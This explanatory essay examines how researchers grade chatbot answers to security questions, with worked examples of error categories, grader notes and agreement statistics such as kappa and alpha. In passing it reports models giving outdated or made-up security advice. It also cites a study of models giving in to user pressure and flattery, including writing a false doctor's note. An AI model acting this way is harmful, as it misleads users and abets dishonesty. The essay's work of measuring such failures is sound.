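| Pattern | Password guidance |
| Theme | Failure to leverage research |
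| Top-level category | Content-related errors |

The same theme includes three other patterns, such as treating HTTPS, which only encrypts the connection, as proof that a website is honest. There were six themes for content and four for communication. These are some of the counts for content errors:

| Error | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete interface steps | 169 | Gemini sent a user to a "Preferences" item that Safari's menu no longer has. |
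| Outdated password advice | 65 | GPT-4 recommended changing passwords regularly. |
| Missing threats | 34 | The models did not tell users with a compromised master password to change every stored password. |
| Over-prescribed products | 19 | Gemini recommended a VPN as protection against phishing. |
| Over-reliance on HTTPS | 15 | Llama took a lock icon as a sign that a site is legitimate. |

Interface steps were clearly the most common content problem, which fits the team's advice not to rely on these models for how-to questions. But the counts can't be turned into error rates, because they combine all 900 GPT-4 answers with Gemini and Llama answers to 172 questions that GPT-4 had answered imperfectly. The paper gives the number of Gemini and Llama answers as 304 in one place but implies 344 in another, and it doesn't explain why the team used 172 questions when GPT-4 had 485 imperfect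 answers.

Broken links and email addresses are among the few errors counted separately for each model. GPT-4 produced them 11 times in 900 answers, while Llama and Gemini together produced them 12 times in 304. Llama and Gemini got only the harder questions, which may partly explain why their combined rate was about three times as high.

It is also unclear how the interface errors were counted. The figures 65, 34 and 19 are numbers of answers, but the interface errors occurred 169 "times", so an answer with five wrong menu steps might have counted once or five times.

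### What the notes and categories leave out

The study's graders had to write a note only when an answer fell short on a criterion. GPT-4's answers did so 701 times across the four criteria, so 2,899 of the 3,600 labels, or 81 percent, needed no note. If someone later doubts that an answer was fully accurate, they can't tell whether the grader checked every claim or missed one, so they have to grade it again.

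The team may also have left out some errors when it gave each answer an error label. The published counts imply that 307 answers fell short on one criterion and 178 on two or more. If each answer received only one label, as the paper's description suggests, many of those 178 probably had an error that the team never labeled.

Free text is hard to merge. If one grader writes "outdated" and another writes "contradicts NIST on rotation", whoever merges the labels has to guess whether they mean the same thing. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked online workers to explain whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. For a sentence about Bush and "his secretary of state", one worker reasoned that only a president has a secretary of state and that presidents live in the country they lead. Another wrote, "He was president." Both were right, but only the first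 explanation shows how the worker reached the answer from the sentence.

Ratings of the notes' quality would probably be unreliable. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), experienced forecasters rated other forecasters' written reasons on a five-point scale, and their agreement was low (average kappa 0.24). It is easier to check whether a note contains something specific, such as a quotation.

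The categories can overlap. Prakash and colleagues list the advice to secure Bluetooth with a VPN under both over-prescribed products and hallucinations, which are facts that a model has made up. The overlap arises partly because some categories describe the error while others, such as "failure to leverage research", suggest a cause, which the team acknowledges is a hypothesis. Categories that describe only what is wrong with the text would be easier to apply consistently. The paper gives agreement scores for the main criteria but not for the error categories, so readers don't know whether another team would have sorted the notes the same way.

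Language models can help with the sorting. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) studied whether 60 models gave in to users who insisted, begged or flattered. Parikh read 40 conversations, wrote 97 initial codes and reduced them to 17 ways of holding firm or giving in. A model that read the same conversations, with only a one-sentence description of the study, came up with all 17. But when other models ranked the categories by how consistently two readers would apply them, the rankings correlated only weakly (0.28) with the observed agreement. A security team could therefore let a model propose categories, but two people should independently sort a sample of the notes before anyone publishes counts.

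The rule of dropping labels that don't recur is the most worrying part of the procedure. It makes sense for finding patterns, but it ignores how serious an error is. GPT-4 gave email addresses in six answers, and none of the addresses worked. If it had instead given one dead address and one scammer's phone number, the team could have dropped both labels. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in one answer out of 900 on average. In a sample of 900 answers, the error has only a 26 percent chance of appearing twice or more, so the team would usually miss it or drop it. A chatbot that answers a million such questions would make the error about 1,100 times.

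### Requiring a quotation as evidence

Some recent studies require graders to quote the text that supports a score. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 benchmarks that test whether language models behave as people want. Two trained coders scored each benchmark on eight qualities as 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (substantive). For every score above 0, they had to quote the benchmark's paper and record the page number.

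The published evidence is less complete than the rule requires. It covers all 30 scores above 0, but only 23 entries contain a quotation and only one has a page number. The coders' own records may be more complete. Readers can still see where the support is weak. For example, one benchmark received a 1 for realistic workflow, but the supporting quotation describes how an experiment divided participants into helpers and workers.

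The other 58 scores were 0, and the coders didn't have to give evidence for them, although the paper's main finding depends on zeros: none of the 11 benchmarks tested whether a model helps users check its answers. The security study has the same gap at the other end of the scale, because its graders didn't have to explain a perfect score. A coder can't quote missing text but can record which sections they searched and what came closest. Readers know about one close call only because the coders disagreed about it when they later scored five more benchmarks. The benchmark's metrics cover explanations, so one coder gave it a 1, while the other argued that the metrics served researchers and not users. The final score was 0.

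Parikh used six language models as graders and required a verbatim quotation for every code. The codes applied to whole conversations, so they didn't show when a model gave in, but the quotations did. When users asked for a false doctor's note, 94 percent of the models' failures came in the first reply, before the user had applied much pressure. When users wanted encouragement to quit their job and trade shares, every failure came in the third or fourth reply. Parikh concluded that scenes like the doctor's note mostly tested whether a model would comply with a request, and much less whether it would give in to pressure.

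Software can check whether a quotation appears in the text, which is particularly useful when the grader is a language model that might invent one. But a genuine quotation doesn't guarantee a good label. For one of Parikh's codes, "held and explained", the model graders' kappa with the author's final labels was only 0.21.

Security graders would also need a rule for omissions. Since a missing warning leaves nothing in the answer to quote, they can quote the sentence in the reference source that makes the warning necessary.

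### Whether written reasons improve the labels

*Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers paid online workers to judge whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search. Each page received five judgements from workers who only chose a label and five from workers who also copied two or three supporting sentences from the page. The researchers compared these labels with existing expert labels.

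| Measure | Label only | Label and quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

These gains came from asking for quotations alone, since the researchers ignored what the quotations said in this comparison. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that the request makes people think harder and discourages cheating. A worker who earns five cents a page can click a label without reading, but finding a plausible quotation takes about as much effort as doing the job properly.

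If explanations help mainly by discouraging careless work, conscientious experts should gain less from them. A small comparison in *ER-Test* (2022) fits this idea. It excluded workers who had made little effort and found agreement of 0.74 for labels alone and 0.70 for labels with explanations. The experiment was meant to measure time, and the difference is too small to suggest that explanations do harm.

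Free-text reasons also seemed to help in Drapeau and colleagues' study. The 51 workers who only answered were right 59 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the 116 who also had to justify their answers. The researchers couldn't rule out that the extra writing had driven away weaker workers. Also, the correct answer to every test question was "yes", so anything that made people readier to say yes would have raised their accuracy.

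Experts may also need more time than McDonnell and colleagues' figures suggest. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2007 experiment in which a researcher and two students labelled film reviews. Marking the phrases behind each label doubled the time they took, though they marked several phrases per review.

None of these experiments tested experts who compare long answers with reference sources, so it isn't clear that notes would make the security labels more accurate. The stronger reason to write notes is that they let someone else check the work. McDonnell and colleagues also had a second worker review the first one's label and quotation, which raised accuracy to 85 percent. Two workers who judged the page separately did hardly better than one. In one case, the first worker marked a page about adopting dogs "definitely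 not relevant" but quoted a passage about dogs that needed a home. The reviewer realised the label was probably a slip and corrected it.

A persuasive note can also mislead a reviewer. Drapeau and colleagues showed workers an argument against their answer. When the researchers had written the argument, 46 percent of workers changed their minds, compared with 20 percent when another worker had written it. The researchers' arguments were better written, but they did not detectably increase the share of changes that were correct. It seems safer for reviewers to choose their own label before reading the note.

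### A short note template

In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), people marked each error in a translation and its severity, then scored the whole text, without classifying the errors by type. Agreement was higher than with an established method that required types, and the work was 32 percent faster. Security graders could likewise record faults first, then choose the level, and categorize the faults later.

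Graders fill in this proposed template once for each fault, so the password answer needs a second entry for its complexity rule.

| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The score that the fault lowers | Accuracy |
| Passage | The exact words at fault, or "missing" | "Regularly updating your passwords can help reduce the risk" |
| Source | The sentence that contradicts the answer or requires the missing point, with its page and the date of the saved copy | The NIST sentence on routine password changes |
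| Reason | One sentence | Routine changes are outdated advice. |
| Severity | Minor or serious, as the codebook defines them | Minor |
| Doubt | Anything that nearly changed the decision | The answer also mentions exposed passwords. |

When an answer has no faults on a criterion, a one-line note is enough, such as "Two sources, 14 claims checked, no close calls." Graders should write the notes themselves. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) required readers to give written reasons and screened out AI-generated reasons, because these would have undermined the human judgements being collected.

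When the team sorts the notes, it should count each fault separately and report the numbers for each model. A serious error stays in the results even if it happened only once.

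## Measuring agreement before the work is divided

A grader's note explains why one person chose a label, but to learn whether others would have chosen it too, a team needs several people to grade the same answers independently. This test matters a great deal in the security study because, after the 72 trial answers, a single grader chose the initial labels for each of the 828 answers that followed. If some graders had been unusually strict, the published percentages would have been lower for reasons unrelated to GPT-4.

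### Cohen's kappa and a worked table

Suppose two graders rate the same 100 answers for accuracy. The counts below are invented, but the mix of labels is close to the study's.

| | B: full | B: partial | B: minimal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full | 65 | 8 | 0 | 73 |
| A: partial | 7 | 17 | 1 | 25 |
| A: minimal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 72 | 26 | 2 | 100 |

The labels match on 65 + 17 + 1 = 83 answers, so raw agreement, or pₒ, is 0.83. Cohen's kappa compares this with pₑ, the agreement two people would reach if each gave out labels at random but in their usual proportions:

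κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

To get pₑ, multiply the two graders' shares for each label and add the products:

pₑ = (0.73 × 0.72) + (0.25 × 0.26) + (0.02 × 0.02) = 0.591

κ = (0.83 − 0.591) / (1 − 0.591) = 0.58

Chance alone would produce about 59 matches. The graders could have exceeded that by at most 41, and they exceeded it by 24.

Cohen's kappa treats every mismatch alike, so "full" against "minimal" counts the same as "full" against "partial". For ordered labels, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) therefore prefers a weighted statistic, in which larger disagreements cost more:

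weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With quadratic weights, the penalty is the squared distance between the two levels, which is 1 for neighbouring levels and 4 for "full" against "minimal". All 17 mismatches in the table are between neighbouring levels, so the average observed penalty is 0.17. Chance would produce about 38 such mismatches and three between "full" and "minimal", for an average penalty of 0.496. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.17/0.496 = 0.66. This is higher than the unweighted 0.58 because the graders never confused the top level with the bottom one, as people labeling at random sometimes would. With linear weights, which reduce the penalty for "full" against "minimal" from 4 to 2, the result is 0.61.

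Quadratic weights can also make agreement look better than it is. If grader A calls half the answers fully accurate and half partially accurate, and grader B always chooses one level lower, they never agree, yet their quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.33. Without weights, it is −0.33. A team that publishes the weighted figure should therefore publish raw agreement too.

A third option is to merge "partial" and "minimal" before calculating kappa. The two mismatches between those levels become matches, so raw agreement rises to 0.85. Chance agreement rises only to 0.60, because so few answers were at the bottom level, and kappa comes out at 0.62. *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data* (Hallgren, 2012) advises researchers to measure agreement on labels in the form they will analyse. The headline figure in the security study is the share of fully accurate answers, so the merged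 kappa would be the most relevant for it. The weighted kappa would suit a study that reports average levels.

### Three or more graders

Cohen's kappa works only for two people. For four, Prakash and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which keeps the formula above but calculates both parts differently. For each answer, one finds the share of all possible pairs of graders whose labels match:

P = Σ n(n − 1) / [m(m − 1)]

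Here *m* is the number of graders, *n* is the number who chose a particular label, and the sum runs over the labels. If three of four graders choose "full" and one chooses "partial", P is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. If they split two against two, P is 0.33. pₒ is the average of P over all answers. pₑ is the sum of the squares of each label's share of everyone's pooled labels.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

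α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The team chooses how to measure the distance between two labels, so alpha can either ignore the order of the levels or take it into account. Unlike Fleiss' kappa, alpha also works when some graders have skipped some answers. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, treats alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two people label everything and order doesn't matter. The two are very nearly equal in that case. For the table above, alpha is 0.586 and kappa is 0.584. With squared distances, alpha and quadratic-weighted kappa are both 0.66.

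None of these statistics shows whether one grader is stricter than another. In the merged version of the table, A and B disagree about whether 15 answers are fully accurate, and the disagreements run almost equally in both directions. A would report that 73 percent of answers are fully accurate, and B would report 72 percent. If A had passed all 15 and B had passed none of them, A would report 80 percent and B 65 percent, but Cohen's kappa would rise slightly, from 0.62 to 0.63. Hallgren describes a known bias that makes kappa tend to be too high when two graders use the labels in different proportions. A consistent difference in strictness is more dangerous for a team about to divide its work than disagreement in both directions, because it doesn't average out over hundreds of answers. The team can easily publish how often each grader used each label in the trial, which would show such a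 difference.

### What the four graders achieved

After three rounds, Prakash and colleagues reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73 for accuracy, 0.63 for completeness and 0.76 for directness. They reported 100 percent agreement for relevancy but no kappa. The paper doesn't give the raw agreement for the first three criteria, but we can estimate it from kappa. If the labels in the trial were distributed like those for all 900 answers, chance agreement on accuracy was 0.73² + 0.26² + 0.01² = 0.60. A kappa of 0.73 then implies raw agreement of 0.60 + 0.73 × 0.40 = 0.89.

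| Criterion | Fleiss' kappa | Chance agreement (estimate) | Raw agreement (estimate) | Answers without a unanimous label, out of 72 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 16 |
| Completeness | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 24 |
| Directness | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 10 |

The last column assumes that every disagreement was one grader against three. If the splits were two against two, fewer disputed answers would produce the same figures. Raw agreement of 0.83 between pairs of graders therefore probably means that all four agreed on the completeness of only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers.

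Completeness was the hardest criterion, probably because a grader has to notice what an answer lacks. The two physicians in the study by Goodman and colleagues also agreed less about completeness than about accuracy. But three surgeons showed the opposite pattern in *ChatGPT provides acceptable responses to patient questions regarding common shoulder pathology* (Ghilzai, Fiedler and colleagues, 2024). They graded 25 answers on the same two scales as Goodman and colleagues, and their intraclass correlation was 0.477 for accuracy and 0.769 for completeness. With so few answers, the 95 percent confidence intervals were wide, from 0.05 to 0.74 for accuracy and from 0.47 to 0.90 for completeness, so the surgeons may not have found accuracy harder.

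Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the levels. This probably made the study's accuracy and completeness figures a little lower than they would have been with a weighted statistic, because hardly any answers were at the bottom level and most disagreements must have been between "full" and "partial". In the worked table, which has a similar mix of labels, quadratic weights add 0.08. Ordinary weighted kappa works for only two graders, but Hallgren notes that the quadratic version is identical to one form of the intraclass correlation, which works for four graders. Alpha with a distance for ordered levels would also have worked.

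### When nearly every answer gets the same label

Kappa can be unreliable when nearly every answer gets the same label, as happened with relevancy. GPT-4's answers were fully relevant 98 percent of the time, so two people assigning labels at random in that proportion would agree on about 96 percent of answers. Graders can therefore beat chance by only about four percentage points. In the following invented cases, two graders each mark 98 of 100 answers as fully relevant and two as not fully relevant.

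| Both say relevant | Graders disagree | Both say not fully relevant | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 97 | 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 96 | 4 | 0 | 0.96 | −0.02 |

Four disagreements in 100 are enough to lower kappa from perfect to slightly worse than chance. In the accuracy table above, four additional disagreements would lower kappa by only about 0.1.

If every grader gives every answer the same label, kappa is undefined, because pₒ and pₑ are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. This may well have happened in the security study. Only 15 of the 900 answers were not fully relevant, so a random sample of 72 would contain about one, and would contain none about 30 percent of the time. Prakash and colleagues were right to report raw agreement, but their 100 percent is weak evidence that the graders would recognise the same irrelevant passage,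 because they had seen at most a few. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports the same problem with a checklist for evaluating a hospital programme, which eight people applied to 20 sets of records. One item had 97 percent agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.027. For five other items, everyone gave identical ratings, so kappa was undefined.

A narrow range of scores has a similar effect. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two people rated evidence and justifications that language models had produced for fact-checks. Their alpha for the coherence of the justifications was −0.043, although 92 percent of their scores were within one point of each other. The paper attributes the low alpha mainly to the narrow range of the scores. That seems reasonable, but it also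 means that the close scores are weak evidence of good grading, because two people who give almost everything a high mark will score closely even if they can't tell a coherent justification from an incoherent one.

Some researchers conclude that raw agreement is the better measure. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, the paper that Prakash and colleagues cite for their kappas, points out that chance correction assumes graders guess on every item, independently and at their usual rates. Trained experts who check claims against a source don't grade this way. McHugh recommends calculating both statistics and thinks that researchers can rely on raw agreement when the raters are well trained and unlikely to guess. Hallgren disagrees and lists reporting percentages of agreement among the common mistakes. On relevancy, though, an expert who marks every answer relevant without reading it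 isn't guessing, but will still agree with a careful colleague 98 percent of the time. Raw agreement can't distinguish this from agreement between two careful graders.

Adjusted statistics don't solve this either. Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that stays low when one label dominates. In the last row of the relevancy table, AC1 is 0.96 even though the graders never marked the same answer irrelevant. For a yes-or-no label, prevalence-adjusted kappa is 2pₒ − 1, which is raw agreement on a different scale.

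Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) used this second adjustment in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a study of a chatbot that helped people reflect on their careers. Two people coded 100 of its messages for nine moves, such as asking an open question or giving advice. The rarest was "challenge", where the chatbot raised a doubt the user hadn't mentioned. Kappa for this code was only 0.34, but the adjusted version was 0.86, and Nepal and colleagues explain the gap by kappa's known problem with rare codes. The adjusted figure implies that the coders agreed on 93 messages. Together, the two figures imply that both coders saw a challenge in only about two messages, and that only one of them did in each of the seven messages they disagreed on. The adjusted figure is high because they agreed that most messages contained no challenge, even though they agreed poorly about which ones did. The low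 kappa was a useful warning, since Nepal and colleagues themselves call this the hardest judgment in their codebook.

For a rare label, the table of counts is the most informative thing to publish, because readers can calculate any statistic they like from it. A team can also add answers to the trial that probably deserve the rare label, such as ones a grader flagged as off-topic on a quick first reading. It should report agreement on those answers separately, because their mix of labels will differ from the main sample's.

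Pooling all the criteria into a single kappa can overstate agreement when some criteria get far more "yes" labels than others. Suppose two graders label at random, saying yes to 90 percent of answers on one criterion and 10 percent on another. Kappa is 0 for each. If the team pools the labels, half of them are "yes", so chance agreement falls to 0.50 while raw agreement stays at 0.82, and kappa rises to 0.64. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a pooled Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 and acknowledges that it exceeds the average for the separate criteria for this reason. In the benchmark audit by Vishwarupe and colleagues, the pooled kappa was 0.85, but the kappa for whether a benchmark tests how a model handles unclear requests was only 0.577. Prakash and colleagues avoided this mistake by reporting each criterion separately.

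### Which answers the graders practised on

The security study's 72 trial answers provide less evidence than 72 unrelated answers would. They came from 30 of the original questions. The team used 20 of these once each and paraphrased the other ten a total of 42 times, so 52 answers belonged to ten families of similar questions. One question had 13 paraphrases. When the researchers compared GPT-4's answer to each paraphrase with its answer to the original, they judged 39 of the 42 mostly or completely similar. A grader who had decided how to treat an outdated tip in one answer could often reuse that decision in the next.

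This affects how precise the published kappas are. If the 72 answers were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for completeness would run from roughly 0.51 to 0.75. If they held only as much information as 30 independent answers, it would run from roughly 0.44 to 0.82. (Both estimates assume that each disagreement was one grader against three.)

The paper also doesn't say whether each of the three rounds used new answers, which could matter more than the paraphrases. If the graders labeled the same 72 answers three times and discussed them between rounds, the final kappa partly measures how well they remembered the discussions. Suppose chance agreement is 0.60 and two graders match on 70 of 100 answers, for a kappa of 0.25. They discuss the 30 disagreements, grade the same answers again and match on 95, for a kappa of 0.88. On 100 new answers, they might match on 75, for a kappa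 of 0.38. If the security graders instead graded 24 new answers per round, a kappa for all 72 would include the early rounds and could understate their final agreement. A kappa for the last round alone would be based on only 24 answers.

Nepal and colleagues measured agreement on different messages from those their coders had practiced on. Two coders first labeled the same 40 messages, compared their results and revised the codebook where they had disagreed. They then independently coded 200 new messages, 100 from the chatbot and 100 from users, to measure agreement. These were about 1 percent of the study's 17,930 messages, but Nepal and colleagues point out that the precision of an agreement score depends on how many items two people code, not on their share of the total.

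A small practice round can expose bad definitions. Vishwarupe and colleagues had their coders try two benchmarks first, which revealed two qualities with an unclear boundary between "absent" and "partial". The researchers tightened both definitions before the coders continued. However, the published kappa covers 11 benchmarks, including the two used for practice, so about a fifth of the scores behind it came from material the coders had trained on.

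Measuring agreement precisely takes far more answers. McHugh suggests at least 30 comparisons and gives this approximate standard error for kappa with two graders:

SE = √[pₒ(1 − pₒ) / n] / (1 − pₑ)

For the worked table, with *n* = 100, the standard error is 0.09 and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.40 to 0.76. With 30 answers and the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.26 to 0.91, which is too wide to base a decision on. Narrowing it to 0.10 on either side would take about 325 answers. Four graders give a more precise estimate from the same number of answers, but the security team would still have had to grade many more than 72 together to estimate kappa to within 0.10.

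Hallgren notes that researchers commonly set a target for agreement before training starts and let coders begin the real work once they reach it. The target needs a limit on the number of attempts, because a team that keeps trying will eventually reach it by luck. If two graders' true kappa is 0.55 and each round has 100 new answers, the chance of getting 0.60 or more is about 30 percent in any one round and about 65 percent at least once in three rounds, even if the graders never improve. A team can solve this by treating the successful round as practice too and confirming the result on a final set of answers that nobody used to write the codebook or train graders. Publishing the kappas from all rounds would also help, since readers could see whether agreement rose steadily or jumped once.

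### What counts as good agreement

Prakash and colleagues divided the remaining answers because they considered their agreement "substantial". The term comes from a scale that Hallgren attributes to Landis and Koch (1977). McHugh attributes the same ranges to Cohen and criticises them as too lenient for health research, because 0.61 already counts as substantial. McHugh proposes calling values from 0.60 to 0.79 "moderate" instead. Hallgren also cites stricter advice from Krippendorff (1980).

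| Criterion | Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.73 | Substantial | Moderate | Tentative conclusions only |
| Completeness | 0.63 | Substantial | Moderate | Discount conclusions |
| Directness | 0.76 | Substantial | Moderate | Tentative conclusions only |

The study cites McHugh's paper, but its description therefore fits the scale that McHugh quotes and rejects, not the one the paper recommends. All three values pass McHugh's minimum of 0.60, but under Krippendorff's rule the finding that 68 percent of answers were complete would be too unreliable to use.

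These boundaries all have little justification. According to *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, Landis and Koch called their own arbitrary. Krippendorff based his on personal experience of content analysis and, as Hallgren reports, accepted that other studies might need different ones. McHugh gives more of an argument, but a weak one, which squares kappa as one would a correlation and treats the result as the share of the data that is reliable. A kappa of 0.73 would then make only 53 percent of the accuracy labels reliable, although pairs of graders probably matched on about 89 percent. Hallgren interprets reliability coefficients without squaring them, so 0.80 means that 80 percent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the items. Read this way, the study's labels look considerably better than McHugh's percentages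 suggest.

James reports that other researchers have criticised fixed thresholds as too rigid for complex or subjective tasks, and that some would rather compare a score with the one obtained by repeating the same task. For a codebook, it seems more useful to ask how much the disagreement could change the published result. Suppose each grader had marked between 71 and 75 percent of answers in the trial as fully accurate. A kappa of 0.63 would then be good enough for reporting an overall figure of 73 percent, because the total would be about the same whoever graded the answers. It wouldn't be good enough for telling users which answers they can trust. If the graders' shares had ranged from 60 to 85 percent, even a higher kappa would not have justified dividing the work.

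### Disagreements worth keeping

Not every disagreement between graders is an error that better training or clearer wording should remove. James argues that disagreement is "not merely 'noise'" and that researchers can learn from differences between annotators, but lose those differences if they reduce everyone's labels to one. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* likewise interprets modest agreement on some criteria as a sign that those judgments are partly subjective. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues were clearly making partly subjective judgments, since each could explain the clinical philosophy behind their ratings.

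Most disagreements about security answers probably have more ordinary causes. Some are mistakes, as when one grader checks a menu path against the vendor's documentation and another forgets to, and these don't reflect different perspectives that the labels should preserve. Others come from gaps in the codebook, such as whether the word "especially" makes outdated password advice acceptable. The team can settle these with a rule, as long as it also applies the rule to earlier answers.

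But some security questions divide experts. Prakash and colleagues criticised all three models for recommending antivirus software without qualification, because research suggests that it isn't always necessary or effective. One expert might consider that qualification necessary and call the answers incomplete. Another might reasonably worry that an ordinary user who reads it will turn off protection they need. As with the psychiatrists, a rule requiring one view would raise agreement only by favouring one side of the dispute.

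A team can find out which kind of disagreement it has by giving graders some of the same answers again a few weeks later, without showing them their first labels. A grader who changes their mind half the time is probably unsure or careless. Two graders who disagree, but who both repeat their original labels and point to the same passages as before, probably hold different standards. People are not always consistent with themselves. McHugh cites a study of bone density X-rays in which the reliability of a single reader's repeated judgments ranged from 0.15 to 0.90. The drug discovery researchers also measured this consistency, but they repeated only five questions, too few to tell an uncertain grader from an unlucky one.

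The four security graders discussed the trial answers on which they had disagreed and gave each a joint final rating. This is a sensible way to produce one score per answer, but the final rating doesn't show whether the graders had split three to one or two to two. Saving the original labels as well would take almost no effort. The team could then report how many answers split the graders evenly, list the questions those answers came from, and calculate the share of complete answers under both the strictest and the most lenient reading. For the antivirus question, those two shares would be more informative than the agreed label.

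## Adding graders after agreement is reached

Prakash and colleagues had four researchers who agreed well enough to grade separately, but they added a fifth because there were 828 answers to read, each about 335 words long. The new researcher learned the codebook on some of the 72 trial answers that the others had already graded, then graded the rest so that the team could measure agreement among all five. The team divided the 828 answers only after this check.

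The team was right to test the newcomer, but the paper doesn't report the agreement among all five graders, or how many of the 72 answers the team used for training and how many for testing. The published kappas cover only the original four. If everyone took an equal share, the newcomer graded about 166 answers, nearly a fifth of the study. Suppose the newcomer was strict and marked 60 percent of those answers fully accurate where the others would have marked 73 percent. That would have lowered the overall figure by 2.4 percentage points, more than its standard error of 1.5.

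The test was probably also easier than the real work. Many of the 72 answers responded to paraphrases of the same few questions, so the newcomer may have trained on one answer and then graded a near-copy of it in the test. A team can avoid this by keeping all the answers to a question and its paraphrases together, either in the training set or in the test.

### How an average can hide a weak newcomer

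In this invented example, the four original graders agree well with each other but not with the newcomer. Readers would have learned little about the newcomer from a single agreement figure for all five graders, because only four of the ten possible pairs include the newcomer.

| Pairs | Number | Matching labels | Kappa, if chance agreement is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two original graders | 6 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
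| Newcomer and an original grader | 4 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| All pairs | 10 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The pooled figure is (6 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.75) / 10 = 0.84. Fleiss' kappa starts from the same average over pairs, so it hides the problem too. A reader who saw only the bottom row would think the five graders agreed moderately well.

A weak newcomer is even harder to notice in a larger team. In a team of *k* people, the newcomer belongs to 2/*k* of the pairs, which is 40 percent for five people and 20 percent for ten. With the same levels of agreement, a team of ten would report 0.87.

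The result also depends on which labels the team uses for the original graders. Prakash and colleagues had discussed the disputed trial answers and given each a joint rating. If a team enters the joint rating as the label of all four original graders, their six pairs automatically agree on every answer. The pooled figure then rises to 0.90, although the newcomer still matches them on only 75 percent of the answers. Prakash and colleagues don't report which labels they used in the five-grader comparison.

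### Three weeks of training and 45 minutes

In the 2026 survey of human evaluation by Mei and colleagues, the two lead authors trained three students over three weeks. After a group meeting, each student coded the same 10 papers alone. In individual discussions, the team compared each student's results with the lead authors' and clarified ambiguous definitions. The students then coded five more papers as a test before working on separate batches. One lead author later checked 105 papers that other people had coded.

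Mei and colleagues compared each student with the lead authors' consensus, so the lead authors' agreement with each other couldn't raise the figure. But they published only the three students' average. An average of 81 percent could come from three similar results or from 92, 90 and 61 percent.

The paper's figures also differ between the description of the method and a sample paragraph that shows researchers how to report a human evaluation briefly.

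| Agreement with the lead authors | Method section | Sample paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions, matching labels | 81% | 73% |
| Yes-or-no questions, kappa | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Multiple-choice questions, kappa | 0.46 and 0.52 | 0.25–0.3 |

The method section also says that all collaborators reached 73 percent agreement. This doesn't match the total for all kinds of question, which comes to 77 percent when the section's own figures are weighted by the number of questions. One set of numbers may come from an earlier draft. Kappa for the yes-or-no questions is about 0.5 in both sets, which is modest for a task that is mostly checking whether a paper reports something.

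Parikh trained newcomers much faster in a study of how language models respond to pressure from users. Two student assistants received the codebook, a one-page sheet and about 45 minutes of instruction with a worked example. The students and Parikh then separately labeled the same 50 conversations, none of which had been used for the codebook's examples. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 for the 17 codes that describe a model's manner, such as naming the user's feelings or offering an alternative.

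The two studies don't show whether the longer training helped, because they used different tasks and statistics and neither compared two amounts of training.

Parikh also published each person's agreement with the majority label of six language models that had labeled the same conversations. One student matched the models better than the other on 12 of the 17 codes, and for warnings the two scored 0.80 and 0.38. The student who scored 0.38 never used the code for models that cite their own nature or rules, and marked "provided an alternative" on all five conversations with Meta's models. Neither the other two people nor the majority of the six models marked it on any of those five. If only this student had coded the conversations with Meta's models, the study could have presented one person's reading of a definition as a distinctive habit of those models.

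When a new grader disagrees with an earlier one, the earlier one may be wrong. Each student marked nine of ten conversations with Anthropic's models as naming the user's feelings, while Parikh, who had written the codebook, marked three.

Parikh later reviewed all three people's labels where they conflicted with the models', accepting 113 disputed marks and rejecting 73. Alpha rose to 0.79. As Parikh acknowledges, the new figure largely measures the consistency of one person's rulings. Correcting three sets of labels by the same rules makes them more alike, even if the three people would disagree just as much about the next conversation. The figure of 0.46 is a better guide to how these people would have graded if they had divided the work.

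### A test for the newcomer

Companies that score school tests add graders by the hundred and have far more data on them. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, analysed the work of 1,329 people who scored short written answers for US school tests in 2017. They too used a three-point scale, giving each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. Applicants learned the scoring rules, studied examples of each score and practised with feedback. To qualify, they had to match experts' scores on at least 7 of the 10 answers in one of two sets. They failed a set if they gave any answer 0 points when it deserved 2, or the reverse.

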